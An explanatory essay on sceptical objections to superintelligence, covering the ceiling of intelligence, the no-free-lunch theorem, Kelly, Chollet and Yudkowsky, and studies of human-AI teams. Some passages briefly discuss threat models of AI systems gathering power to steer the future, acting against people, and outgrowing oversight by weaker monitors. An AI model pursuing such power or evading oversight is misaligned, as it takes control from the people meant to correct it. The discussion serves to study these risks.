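# Could a superintelligence change human destiny? Sceptical objections and the ceiling of intelligence

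## The sceptical claim, the reply, and what each has to show

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that is, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard wording, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The wording appears in a 2006 article that *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes at length. Bostrom counts wisdom and skill with people among the fields, as well as creative work in science. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. A chess program would not qualify, however strong, because it has only one skill.

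Bostrom defines superintelligence by its ability, which leaves open what it could do to the world. Some people expect it to transform human life or end it, while others think it would make surprisingly little difference.

In this debate, changing human destiny means deciding whether humanity survives, who controls its future, or how people live in the long run. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace examines a path on which AI systems gradually gather power and resources until they, rather than people, steer the future. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted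 that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Gautam Mukunda, in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), thinks that forecast deserves suspicion.

Good and bad outcomes both count as changing human destiny. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that the question of whether AI transforms society comes before the question of whether the transformation helps or harms. An optimist who expects the end of disease and a pessimist who expects the end of the species therefore agree that AI will transform society, and the sceptic disagrees with both.

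### The argument from the ceiling

A common sceptical argument has three steps once someone spells it out:

1. The best people already perform near the ceiling of what intelligence can achieve, so an entity smarter than any human would do only slightly better.
2. Slightly better performance brings little extra power.
3. A superintelligence would therefore not reshape the human future.

Step 1 claims that, on the tasks that matter, the best people do about as well as anything could. Someone can accept this without believing that the human brain is the best possible brain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about many areas, though not about chess.

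The sceptical argument works only if step 1 is true in every field through which a superintelligence might affect humanity's fate. If people were close to the ceiling in diplomacy, investment and medicine but far below it in designing viruses, that one gap could be enough. Someone who rejects the argument therefore needs to name only one field with room for improvement, but must also explain how doing better in that field would lead to power.

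Mathematics is already an awkward case for step 1. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts the proof among the results that any serious sceptic must now address. A sceptic can fairly easily reply that proving theorems is not the same as having power.

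That answer makes the argument depend on step 2, a claim about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves when its intelligence rises and everything else stays the same. The claim looks weakest in contests. A sprinter who is only one per cent faster than the rest of the field still wins the race. AI Impacts argues that the value of doing better at competitive tasks does not tail off, because what counts is one's standing relative to an opponent. If every side improves, nobody ends up better off than before. Control of the future is at least partly a contest of this sort, whereas treating cancer is not, and doing slightly better at it may bring only a small benefit.

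The number of AI systems also complicates step 2. Grace guesses that AI systems which together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. A vast number of copies of a mind only a little better than the best human would fall somewhere between. Extra copies help a great deal when there are more problems than people to work on them, but not on a task that one competent person can already do perfectly.

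Positive evidence for step 2 is thin. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an early sceptical essay, relies here on the fact that we do not know whether intelligence "quickly hits diminishing returns". That is a fair reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be powerful, but it does not justify confidence that it would be weak.

### The argument from power

A sceptic can also object without claiming that intelligence has a ceiling. On this view, a superintelligence could think far better than any human and still not change much, because a lack of intelligence is not what limits power.

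Mukunda argues this way, and his main example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that Los Alamos, the laboratory where Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and Robert Oppenheimer worked, accounted for 4% of the total cost of almost $2 billion. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced the uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. But a share of the cost is a poor guide to what the thinking contributed, just as the price of a car's brakes is a poor guide to their importance. Oppenheimer's testimony to Congress in 1945, which Mukunda also quotes, supports both sides, since he said the bomb could not have been built without scientists or by scientists alone. The example does show that brilliant people were held back by a bottleneck, meaning a scarce input other than intelligence, such as materials, time or permission,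 that limits the result. It doesn't show how much sooner a better mind would have got past it.

Grace gives different evidence, citing cases where one party is much smarter than another but does not rule it. Elephants do not govern gnats, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of domination. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help in gaining power, and an AI system might start with none of them.

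One could object that people are too similar for such comparisons to tell us much. Grace disagrees, arguing that the distance between mediocre and excellent human performance is often large compared with the distance below it. That may be right, but every comparison on the list stays within the range of existing minds, and most are between people who can hire, copy or outvote each other. The comparisons make it implausible that a modest advantage in intelligence wins automatically, but they are much weaker evidence about an advantage of the size in Bostrom's definition.

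The sceptic also has to explain why humans, the cleverer species, came to dominate the other apes. Grace attributes that success mostly to shared and accumulated knowledge, since a genius alone in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching a pot of water. This is a good explanation, but it helps the sceptic less than it first seems to, because Grace's own best guess is that AI systems would outdo people at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

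Different evidence would test the argument from power and the argument from the ceiling. A machine that predicted wars far better than any team of analysts would refute the claim that people are near the ceiling at this task, but Mukunda could accept that result without revising the argument from power. Slow and expensive work on new power stations would support Mukunda's argument, but it would not be evidence of how well a mind can think.

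Many sceptics now hold a milder view than either argument. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to them, finds that in their best arguments they dispute the speed and scale of the change enthusiasts predict, but not its direction. This is a large concession on the question of human destiny. A transformation that takes fifty years instead of five is easier to live through, but it would still change how people live in the long run.

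### The reply, and what it leaves unproved

The standard reply to the argument from the ceiling is that it uses the wrong comparison. In *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser argues that the human level of ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence". Evolution left it where it is because of constraints such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. Einstein and a village idiot are far closer to each other in intelligence than either is to a mouse, however large the gap between them may seem. The proper comparison for a superintelligence is with the highest intelligence that physics allows, and the best human so far is only partway to that limit.

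Muehlhauser then lists ways a machine could pass that point. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine could pass signals about four million times faster. A brain can't quickly perform any computation that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps, so it relies on doing many things in parallel. A computer can run long sequences quickly as well as work in parallel. It also doesn't have to fit in a skull and can fill a building. Programmers could design a machine to weigh evidence more soundly than people do, and the machine could inspect and edit its own workings, which people can barely do.

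These are advantages in equipment. The figure of four million, for instance, is the ratio of the speed of light to 75 metres per second. It compares signal speeds and is not evidence that anything thinks four million times better. More and faster equipment usually improves performance, but how much depends on the task.

A sceptic can accept that human intelligence is not at a physical limit. Maciej Ceglowski does so in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on the site Idle Words that goes on to ridicule most of the fears about AI. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but motorcycles do. No physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and Ceglowski sees no reason to think that we are anywhere near the natural limit. But the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and he calls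 this an empirical question that we don't know how to answer.

So the reply depends on three claims that it doesn't prove: that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, that some person or machine can reach those higher levels, and that reaching them would bring power.

The appeal to evolution has some force on brain size. If the width of the birth canal helped set the human level of intelligence, it would be an odd coincidence for that level to be the highest any mind could reach. This is a good argument against the idea that human brains are the best possible brains, but a much weaker one against step 1, which is about tasks. If a task is easy enough, minds of very different quality can all do it as well as it can be done, so it is no coincidence that humans can too.

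MIRI restates Muehlhauser's reply about reaching superintelligence to fit present machines. It says, "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities", and adds that engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists. Someone could accept that conclusion and still expect progress to stop a little higher up. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human expertise and concludes that the limits to prediction are real, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, possibly mastering domains that are now too hard for people.

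In his essay, Muehlhauser says little about power except that nothing in principle prevents machines from surpassing people at designing technology as thoroughly as they already do at arithmetic. This observation does not weaken the argument from power.

### Headroom, and a game that has none

Arguments about "room" easily go wrong because people measure it from different points. The human level on a task is the performance of the best people at it, and any statement of it should specify whether they work alone, in teams or with tools. The theoretical maximum is the best performance that logic and physics allow any reasoner. The attainable ceiling is the best performance possible with the information and resources available, and it is often lower than the theoretical maximum. Headroom is the distance from the human level to the attainable ceiling. A perfect score is only the top of a measuring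 scale and may be impossible to reach.

A weighted coin shows why the last distinction matters. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and a player must call each toss in advance. The best policy is to call heads every time, which is right on 70% of tosses. The other 30% is irreducible error, meaning error that no reasoner could remove because the outcome is random or the needed information cannot be obtained. A player who instead calls heads on a random 70% of tosses, to match the coin, is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. That player's headroom is 70 − 58 = 12 percentage points. Someone who compared the player with a perfect score would see a gap of 42 points and overestimate the room for improvement by a factor of 3.5.

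The 30% is irreducible only for a player who has to call before the toss and cannot watch the hand. With a fast camera and permission to call while the coin is in the air, a good enough physicist might do much better. Sceptics who appeal to irreducible error therefore need to show that the missing information is out of reach, not just that people have never had it.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the standard example of a task with no headroom. Each of the nine squares holds a nought, a cross or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and many of those can never occur in play. A careful child soon learns to avoid losing by completing a line when possible, blocking the opponent's line when necessary, answering a corner opening with the centre and a centre opening with a corner, and watching for double threats. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the attainable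 ceiling against an opponent who makes no mistakes is ½ a game. The child already gets ½, so the headroom is zero, and a superintelligence playing in the child's place would also get ½.

Even in noughts and crosses, how much skill can help depends on the opponent. After a corner opening, the opponent has eight possible replies, and only the centre avoids a loss against best play. Against someone who doesn't know this, a good choice of opening wins games that another would only draw, so the opponent's weakness leaves a little headroom for skill.

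AI Impacts suggests several kinds of real task on which a machine would have little headroom to outperform people. On some, such as solving a Rubik's cube reliably, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. On others, people have already gained most of the available value. A machine might improve the design of forks twice as fast as human designers do, but forks are perhaps 95% as good as they can be, so the gain would be small. Still other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard. Weather, for example, is chaotic, so an AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than people can.

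Large improvements on human performance seem more likely where thinking time limits progress, or where people use clearly clumsy methods, as they did in mental arithmetic. A person can hold only a few digits in mind, but holding digits is not inherently hard, so it was perhaps predictable before calculators existed that machines would be much better at arithmetic.

Some writers on AI safety think that tasks resembling noughts and crosses are rare in the real world. The AI Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our intelligence, when it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search all the best strategies, and when its known rules give us no easy way to prove that a given goal is unreachable. A companion entry, *real is rich*, argues that nearly every real-world problem may qualify, because most things in the world affect so many others. For example, a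 player in a real game can distract the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking, and the printed rules don't prevent any of this.

This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a practical task has no headroom, but a weaker reason to believe the headroom is large, since a strategy nobody has ruled out may still not work. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, "but it isn't obvious", and she describes what the world might look like if there were little. Superb machine prosecutors would face superb machine defence lawyers, and verdicts would come out much as before. Better advertising would soon meet better resistance. Science would have a short golden age and then slow down again, except in areas where thinking had been the main bottleneck.

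## The objection that intelligence is not a single scale

Headroom is easiest to define for one task at a time. Calling something a "superintelligence" requires ranking whole minds, which some critics say is impossible. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued this in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the site The Technium.

### Kelly's many dimensions

Kelly objects to a picture in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that places small animals near one end of a line, geniuses further along and superhuman machines beyond them. Kelly thinks this repeats the old mistake of seeing evolution as a ladder that leads up to humans, when bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have. On this view, intelligence is a bundle of abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional understanding and memory, which different minds have in different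 proportions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic. Nobody has a measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that future AI will be alien to us but not necessarily above us.

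Intelligence is not a single scale, but one mind can still be smarter than another. If one mind scores 9 at arithmetic and 3 at reading faces, and another scores 3 and 8, which is smarter depends on how much weight arithmetic gets, and nothing in nature fixes the weights. But a mind that scores 12 and 11 beats both under any weighting. Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind far ahead in practically every field, so his definition doesn't need a single scale.

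The objection is stronger against graphs that show intelligence shooting upwards over time, because they need one number for the vertical axis. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that any formula for such a number would be arbitrary. If one formula gave a system a score of 3.56, another about as plausible would give it a very different score. They also think an AI that outperforms people at virtually everything is much less likely than one that is far ahead at some things and behind at others, because machines and brains work differently and so should fail at different tasks.

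If that forecast is right, as it may well be, no superintelligence in Bostrom's strict sense will ever exist. But a large lead in one dangerous field could still be enough to change human destiny. The remaining human strengths would protect people only if the system depended on those strengths. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that each new field in which machines pull ahead makes it harder to defend the hope that the strengths on each side will cancel out and leave people and machines roughly level.

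Only one part of Kelly's essay depends on there being a ceiling near the human level. Kelly argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence is presumably finite too, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. He gives no evidence that they are. Elsewhere he expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, though never in all of them at once. A limit also makes little difference unless it is close. For example, the speed of light limits all travel, but it is about a million times the speed of an airliner.

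### Machines larger than people

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) applied this style of reasoning to size in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on 1 April. They offer seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They argue that because there are infinitely many such measures, any machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size in narrow dimensions.

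Other proofs mimic different sceptical arguments. In one, humans are universally large because they can stand on chairs or climb on each other's shoulders, and no physical law limits how far they can take this. In another, no machine could be larger than that machine and a human together.

The parody refutes the claim that comparing intelligence is meaningless, because the choice of measure matters only in close cases. People could argue about whether a lamp post is larger than a sumo wrestler, but a container ship is larger than either by any measure anyone would use. Likewise, we may have no way to rank a squirrel against a parrot in intelligence, yet still be able to say that a particular machine is far more intelligent than we are.

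The comparison with size doesn't show that anyone can build a machine that surpasses people in every kind of thinking, as a container ship surpasses them in every measure of size. Measures of size tend to rise together, since something tall and wide is usually heavy as well. Different kinds of thinking may not improve together in a machine, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that they won't.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

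François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, has a narrower target than Kelly. In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), he argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until AI far surpassed human intelligence. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes most of the argument and answers it passage by passage.

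Chollet argues first that intelligence is specialised for a situation, as an octopus's is for living as an octopus and a human's for living as a human. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, since it comes prepared for hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. Children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence. Second, he argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Third, people with extremely high IQs don't have a matching influence on the world. Fourth, the environment limits intelligence, not the brain. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language and no writing, and Chollet sees no sign that people's opportunities exceed their potential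 even today. He concludes that better brains would not make progress explode, because progress comes from civilisation as a whole.

Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience before it can handle a new situation, but he denies that this tells us how much. An AI might need only three days to learn to use an octopus's body, in which case the need for experience would have no practical importance. People at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to fly aircraft, which their ancestors never did. The case of children who grow up alone is also poor evidence that nobody could design a brain that develops without company. Human children have almost always had company, so evolution did not select for such a brain.

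This seems right. Chollet's first step shows that ability depends on how well a mind fits its surroundings, but it sets no limit on how good that fit can be or how many surroundings one mind can fit.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The second step sounds decisive, so the exact wording of the theorem matters. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a search through a finite set of places, each of which has a value from a finite list. A problem, f, is any assignment of values to places. A search method, a, visits one new place after another and chooses each on the basis of the values found so far. If d is the sequence of values found after m different places, then for any two methods a₁ and a₂

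Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. In words, averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well, however one scores the values it finds. A method that beats random search on some problems must lose to it on others by the same total amount.

A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, and each is empty or holds a coin, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rows. A searcher may open two boxes and succeeds by finding a coin. One method is to open the left box and then the middle one. Another is to open the left box and, if it is empty, the right one. Four of the eight rows are "ordered", meaning that every box to the right of a coin also holds a coin.

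| Rows in which the searcher finds a coin | Four ordered rows | Other four rows | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then middle | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Left, then right | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The methods tie over all eight rows, because an empty left box carries no information about the other two. Opening the right box is better in a world that contains only ordered rows, and the searcher who knows this wins more often.

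The tie depends on a strict condition. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the sharpened version of the theorem, which states that all methods perform equally over a set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the values among the places always produces another problem in the set. The ordered rows fail this second requirement because moving a lone coin from the right box to the middle gives a row outside the set. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

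By a related theorem, any program that learns from examples to sort things into two classes is right about 50% of the time on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over every possible way of sorting them. But Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that almost all of those ways are noise. Of all the strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most 1 in 512 can come from a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data are far more regular than most such strings. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks still fitted the correct labels better than random ones, and the researchers could prove that what the networks learned would carry over to new cases. A single learner biased towards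 simple patterns can therefore do well in many fields that look unrelated.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert calls the theorem's equal weighting of all problems a tool for proving other results, not a description of the real world. He also warns that even if some problems are more likely than others, that fact alone doesn't justify any particular method, because a method has to suit the problems that actually occur. So the theorem doesn't rule out a general problem-solver for our world, but that doesn't prove that anyone can build one much better than a human.

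If the theorem made superhuman intelligence impossible, it would also make it impossible for humans to be more intelligent than octopuses. Chollet's later paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) counts human intelligence among the methods that perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. On that average, a person does no better than an octopus or a random guesser.

Yudkowsky illustrates what generality can still mean by comparing ways of predicting a coin. Someone who always gives heads a 73% chance does perfectly if the coin has that bias and badly otherwise. Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), adapts to any bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about two chances in three. A human can do better still by noticing when the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a pattern for which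 Laplace's rule only gives heads a chance that approaches one in three. Each predictor handles more of the patterns that our world produces than the one before, and the theorem does not rule out a predictor that handles more of them than a human does.

Some researchers use the no free lunch theorem to deny that humans are general and still expect machines to overtake them. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. They think evolution tuned people to a narrow set of tasks and left them blind to the rest. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had said much the same on a podcast in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains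 are extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis also granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. They disagree about whether to call the human mind general, but neither puts the ceiling of intelligence near the human level. If anything, a species that specialises in surviving on the savannah should leave machines a lot of room to do better in fields that evolution never tested.

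### The tangled bank

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tries to preserve the idea behind the theorem without relying on the mathematics. In a July 2017 essay, now on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he contrasts two pictures of intelligence. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is a single quantity that runs from rocks at the bottom to near-omniscience at the top. In the evolutionary picture, intelligence is adaptation to a small subset of all possible problems, and many kinds of mind coexist like the plants and insects on the "tangled bank" at the end of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

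Hoel's principle is that adapting a mind to some problems handicaps it on others, so any generalist would lose to specialists in each field. He asks us to imagine a "superorganism" fitter in every environment than the creatures that live there now. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No such animal could exist, even though we can define it. Likewise, Hoel thinks no single brain could play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination.

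The analogy sets too high a standard. The superorganism has to beat every specialist at its own speciality, whereas a superintelligence has to beat only people, who in Hoel's picture are one species with one niche. A reader who commented on the essay argued that trade-offs apply only at the limit of what is possible, and that humans may be far from that limit, just as lizards are worse than humans at a huge variety of problems without being better at most others. Bostrom's definition also allows the superintelligence to be a network of computers, so a large collection of specialist programs would qualify if it passed each problem to the right program.

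Hoel's argument therefore holds only if trade-offs impose a ceiling at about the human level. Part of his evidence for this in 2017 was that a network trained on one task did badly at another. In a later note, he accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks. He expects AI as general as a human within his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### What very clever people can show

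Chollet's third step looks more like ordinary evidence. He reasons that if brains mattered most, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would take over the world. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who responded to the essay on the blog Windows on Theory, agrees that people who changed history typically had more than intelligence to help them. Barak cites William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who spent most of his adult life in obscurity.

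Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, answered Chollet by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. These examples are a good answer to the claim about unsolvable problems, but a weaker one on taking over the world, because none of the three governed a country.

A bigger difficulty is that IQ ranks people against one another. Test designers usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 160 places someone four standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 30,000. It doesn't mean that the person thinks 1.6 times as well as the average person. IQ measures how rare a mind is among humans and provides no unit for measuring a mind outside the human range.

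The range of human intelligence may be very narrow. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each of them, only one person in 1,024 would have the full set, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be much the same in everyone, with people differing only in its details. So the most intelligent humans may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. Someone who studied only chimpanzees would be wrong to conclude that no ape could ever reach the Moon just because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

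Yudkowsky also argues that even if a mind far beyond von Neumann's would be powerful, von Neumann himself would still have been about as impressive as he was, so his example hardly helps us decide. This is mostly right. Like Grace's figures on IQ and income, the record of very clever people counts against the idea that a modest advantage in intelligence wins automatically, but it includes no one far above the human range.

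The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has offered a variant, which Hoel quotes and rejects. Chiang observes that nobody with an IQ of 130 or 160 has managed to raise another person's from 70 to 100, and concludes that we should doubt that a clever machine could make a cleverer one. But programmers rewrite programs every day, which nobody knows how to do with a brain.

### Brains and surroundings

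In the fourth step, Chollet says that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. Such a large speedup would show that brains had been holding the work back. It would also partly support Chollet's claim, because other obstacles would cancel 95% of the extra speed. More than one thing can limit progress at once, and neither writer has data on how much each limit matters.

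Chollet argues that whenever one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, so real systems improve at a steady rate or level off. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time because people found ways around each bottleneck. This refutes Chollet's general rule, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could improve rapidly on its own, since the economy's growth took centuries and billions of people worked on the bottlenecks.

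None of this requires a ceiling on intelligence, so the fourth step is a form of the argument from power.

Barak disagrees with Chollet here. He argues that humans have made a good deal of progress in 200,000 years, so simulating average humans in larger numbers and at higher speed would accelerate science. This argument is a problem for anyone who relies on a ceiling of intelligence, because it doesn't require any mind to be better than average. Barak thinks science is already accelerating, because better physics gives us better computers and better computers help with physics. He expects progress to come from better tools rather than simulated people, and he compares treating algorithms as a new species to treating the weather as a god. He agrees with the alarmists that we might build technology that we can't predict and that could do great harm.

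Chollet has since made an argument that does depend on a ceiling near human intelligence. He makes it in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet defines intelligence as a conversion ratio, which Towell explains as how much general understanding a mind gets from a given amount of experience. Such a ratio has a best possible value. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder, and writes that a ball that is already nearly round has little left to gain. Towell takes him to mean that human minds are already close to the best possible value.

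Towell replies that human intelligence is close to optimal only on the kinds of problem evolution tested. Conscious thought can hold about seven items at once, but the shape of a protein depends on how many parts of it affect each other at the same time. People worked on predicting those shapes for decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely succeeded. Even if human learning were as efficient as learning can be, a mind that learned equally efficiently from 10,000 times the experience would end up knowing far more. Chollet answers that people can mostly get speed, memory and perfect recall from tools. Towell thinks this confuses storage with thought, because someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook still has to work out how they are related a few at a time.

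## People with tools as the proper comparison

Chollet answers that people can get speed and memory from tools. A more ambitious version of this argument counts whatever people can use as part of human ability, so that perhaps nothing will ever far surpass humanity, however good machines become. Narayanan and Kapoor reach this conclusion by comparing AI with people who have AI to help them, while the physicist David Deutsch argues that a human mind can already understand anything that any mind can.

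### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Knowledge and technology account for the difference, and in a sense they make modern humans "superintelligent" compared with people who had neither. So biology doesn't fix what humans can do. A diagram that puts the human brain at one point on a line and AI at a higher point leaves out the tools people can use, including AI.

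They conclude that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than people who can use it, except where speed matters. A chess player with a program's help, for example, can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few real tasks need rapid calculation or very fast reactions. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

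Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and they expect human ability to rise along with them. This is therefore not quite the argument from the ceiling, although their predictions about forecasting and persuasion do rely on a ceiling. They would prevent a loss of control by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

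The history of technology is less reassuring than the sceptics suggest. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, asks how people developed technology if not through intelligence. When a society with guns met one without them, the contest was often very one-sided, even though people on both sides had the same kind of brain. An enormous gap in power can therefore exist without any biological difference. A machine that gathered knowledge and built tools much faster than people do would have this kind of advantage, regardless of where it ranked on a scale of intelligence.

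### A comparison that people can't lose

The same reply objects that the claim about people with AI is true "by construction". If an AI gets 90% of the answers right on some task, a person who passes on its answers also gets 90%. With the best strategy, the pair can never do worse than the AI alone, even if the person contributes nothing, so every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human.

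In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, recalls the parody about supersized machines. It likens comparing AI to people with tools to saying that a human standing on a train is larger than the train. Its example of a clear gap in intelligence is the one between Mozart and a tree shrew. One could add that a tree shrew with Mozart's help would compose as well as Mozart, but this would not be evidence of the tree shrew's own ability.

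The important comparison is between a person working with an AI and the AI alone. If the two together do much better, Narayanan and Kapoor have described a real human strength, but if they do no better, the person is contributing nothing.

The comparison also assumes that the AI is on the person's side. Those who fear a superintelligence worry that it would act against people, who would have to face it with whatever other systems they could trust. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this by proposing that simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones, with audits, monitoring and limits on access. But such oversight presumably gets harder as the gap in ability between the two systems grows. Giving people tools doesn't make that gap irrelevant, because the more capable system can also use tools and hire people.

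### When the human adds something

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. The argument from tools depends on synergy, because augmentation shows only that AI is useful.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unaided people. But only 171 of the measurements came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The same researchers found this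 pattern in 2024, when most of the systems were older kinds of AI.

In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People working with the AI would have been right four percentage points more often if they had always used its answer.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a pair can win. Suppose a doctor makes a yes-or-no diagnosis, sees the AI's diagnosis and then decides. If the doctor always keeps a diagnosis that the AI shares, the pair can differ from the AI only where the doctor overrules it. Each correct overruling gains a case and each mistaken one loses a case, so

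accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI = P(doctor overrules correctly) − P(doctor overrules mistakenly).

When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the pair therefore outperforms both only if the doctor is right more than half the time when overruling the AI. Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical studies, five of which used a simulated AI. The last column here follows from their counts.

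| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Correct share of overrulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammation, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

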